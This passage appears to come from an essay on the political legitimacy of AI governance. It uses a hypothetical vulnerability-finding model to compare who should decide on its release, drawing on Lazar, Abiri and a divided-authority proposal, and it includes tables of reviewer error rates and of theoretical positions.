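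The most serious problem with this view is that the state also wants to use the flaws. WannaCry used a tool that an American intelligence agency had developed in secret, and an agency that breaks into foreign computers has a reason to delay repairs. President Trump's June 2026 order lets the head of that same agency decide which models the voluntary tests cover. Voters can't easily punish a bad decision they never hear about, and patients in a hospital abroad can't vote on it. In the worst case, a leader could use the model to seize power.

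Wroe's defenders can reply that a company is even less accountable to the public, and that legislators and judges with security clearances can examine secret decisions. This reply is persuasive against company control but much weaker against control by a civilian regulator separate from the intelligence agencies, since such a regulator would be just as much a part of the state.

*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) argues that governments may also lack the practical ability to take charge while private firms make many of the most important decisions.

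### What makes power through algorithms legitimate

Most of these theorists wrote about people who give orders and can punish disobedience. AI companies more often govern by removing options. When a chatbot refuses to write attack code, the user has no order to disobey. Lazar imagines a virtual world called Pre-Emptopolis, whose software makes every forbidden act impossible. It needs no police and no duty to obey the law, but its residents could reasonably ask what gives the designers the right to choose the rules. A theory that covers only coercion would miss much of an AI company's power.

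In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), Lazar proposes three tests for such power:

- What is it for? The ends must be good ones.
- How do its holders use it? They must be consistent, give reasons, and allow challenges and review.
- Who holds it? They must have the authority to do so, which for important institutions should come from the people they govern.

Good results satisfy only the first test. During the Covid pandemic, Apple and Google designed the system that let phones warn people about contact with an infected person. They chose a version that protected privacy but could not support the work of human contact tracers. That may have been the right balance, but Lazar objects that two companies made the choice for everyone, when public health authorities in democracies should have made it.

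If the company in the example gave the flaw finder only to trusted defenders, as Anthropic did with its most capable model in April 2026, it could easily have a good purpose. It would still fail the second test if it chose them in secret and heard no appeals, and the third because nobody outside the company authorised it to choose. Lazar allows an exception for grave emergencies, when unaccountable power may be the only way to protect something important enough to justify it. This exception would let the company hold the model back tonight, but not keep deciding alone for a year.

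*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) adds that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to find out whether those who govern them do so legitimately. By this standard, the company would have to explain who gets access, under what rules and how to object, but it would not have to publish the flaws.

Gilad Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" differently, to mean that the people subject to power widely believe its holders use it rightfully. For example, social media companies gave billions of people new ways to speak and organise, but many users still asked why a few firms should make the rules. Abiri recommends making AI rules in public institutions that people already recognise, explaining the rules in familiar terms and guaranteeing impartial review of decisions.

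Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions on users' posts. Abiri and Lazar agree that the board gives careful reasons and may often be right, but that it has its powers because Meta chose to create it. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that Anthropic's published principles for Claude provide transparency but not democratic authorisation.

The two definitions can still give different results. A popular company could persuade the public to trust it with the flaw finder, which might satisfy Abiri's definition without giving the company any right to decide. A properly elected government could rightfully delay the release even if the decision were unpopular. Public belief affects whether people will cooperate, but Lazar's tests are more useful for deciding who should hold the power.

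They have most difficulty with the third test. Lazar wants authority to come from the community subject to the power, but a flaw finder affects people in nearly every country, and no democratic procedure includes them all. A national legislature can authorise a decision only for its own citizens. For the hospital abroad, the best available substitute may be early warning, published reasons and a right to complain, which would give it considerably less say than a vote.

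### Dividing authority among several bodies

If every candidate has a serious defect, one response is to let none decide alone. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose a system modelled on James Madison's plan for the US Constitution, in which four "societal actors" check one another: people, the state, enterprises and AI itself. They call some AI systems actors, without claiming that AI is conscious, because others must adapt to these systems' operations, treat their outputs as decisions and can't easily bypass them.

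Their design has a central layer for stability and a distributed layer for freedom and experiment. The central layer could include publicly owned AI, an oversight body with the power to demand documents, and a ban on letting AI make certain decisions, such as criminal sentences. In the distributed layer, communities could refuse some uses of AI, people could override it where the stakes are high, and an AI system's permission to make decisions would expire unless someone renewed it.

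For the flaw finder, a regulator might set the conditions of release, courts would hear appeals, and hospitals and software makers would decide how to use the model on their own systems. The company's permission could expire after 90 days, and to renew it, the company would have to show that experts were catching up with repairs.

Dividing authority has a drawback. Suppose three independent reviewers each recognise a dangerous release 70% of the time and wrongly object to a safe one 10% of the time.

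| Rule | Dangerous releases stopped | Safe releases wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 70% | 10% |
| Any of the three can block | 97% | 27% |
| Two of the three must object | 78% | 3% |

If a mistaken release could be catastrophic, it makes sense to let any reviewer block it. For ordinary models, a majority rule is better than a single reviewer because it wrongly releases fewer models and wrongly blocks fewer. But real reviewers would share methods and information, so they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the gains from using several reviewers would be smaller.

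Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues warn of "governance theater", in which committees multiply and decisions stall. They assume a liberal democracy with a market economy, and leave the question of who answers for harm to later work. This is a large omission because when several bodies share a decision, each can blame the others. The law would have to name one body as answerable for each part of the decision.

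Counting AI as an actor seems the weakest part of the proposal. Madison's system works because legislators, judges and presidents want to protect their own powers and have the legal means to do it. Nobody intends a model to have that motive or those means, and a company might welcome the chance to shift some of the blame onto its product. The separation of powers among people, the state and companies would work just as well without AI as a fourth actor.

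### Where the theories agree and part

None of the six positions gives the company an unlimited right to release the flaw finder. Even Nozick's would forbid release if it exposed strangers to harm that nobody could compensate. Under all six, the attacker should also be held responsible for an attack, though this does little for the victims if the attacker can't be caught. Most of the practical disagreement about release is over which public body should make the final decision and how much it should leave to the company. The disagreement about profits is much deeper, because it depends on whether the company's owners were ever entitled to them.

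| Position | Who may decide on release | Who answers for harm, besides the attacker | Who gets the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical liberal and libertarian | The company, unless it puts others at risk of harm it can't compensate | The company, in court, if it violated someone's rights | The owners |
| Liberal egalitarian | A public body that gives reasons all citizens could accept | That body to the public; the company for negligence | Everyone, under rules that most benefit the worst off |
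| Republican | Any body that follows known rules and faces effective challenge | Every holder of power, to the people it affects | Mostly open, as long as wealth does not bring domination |
| Socialist and economic-democratic | A public owner, or employees under public limits | The public owner to voters, or managers to employees and the public | The public or the employees |
| Public-utility and antimonopoly | The company, on a regulator's conditions | The company, to the regulator and the courts | Owners up to a fair return; customers beyond that |
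| National security | The government | Ministers, to the legislature and voters | Mostly open |
| **Common ground** | Nobody may expose strangers to irreparable harm at will | Whoever had a duty to prevent the harm | None |
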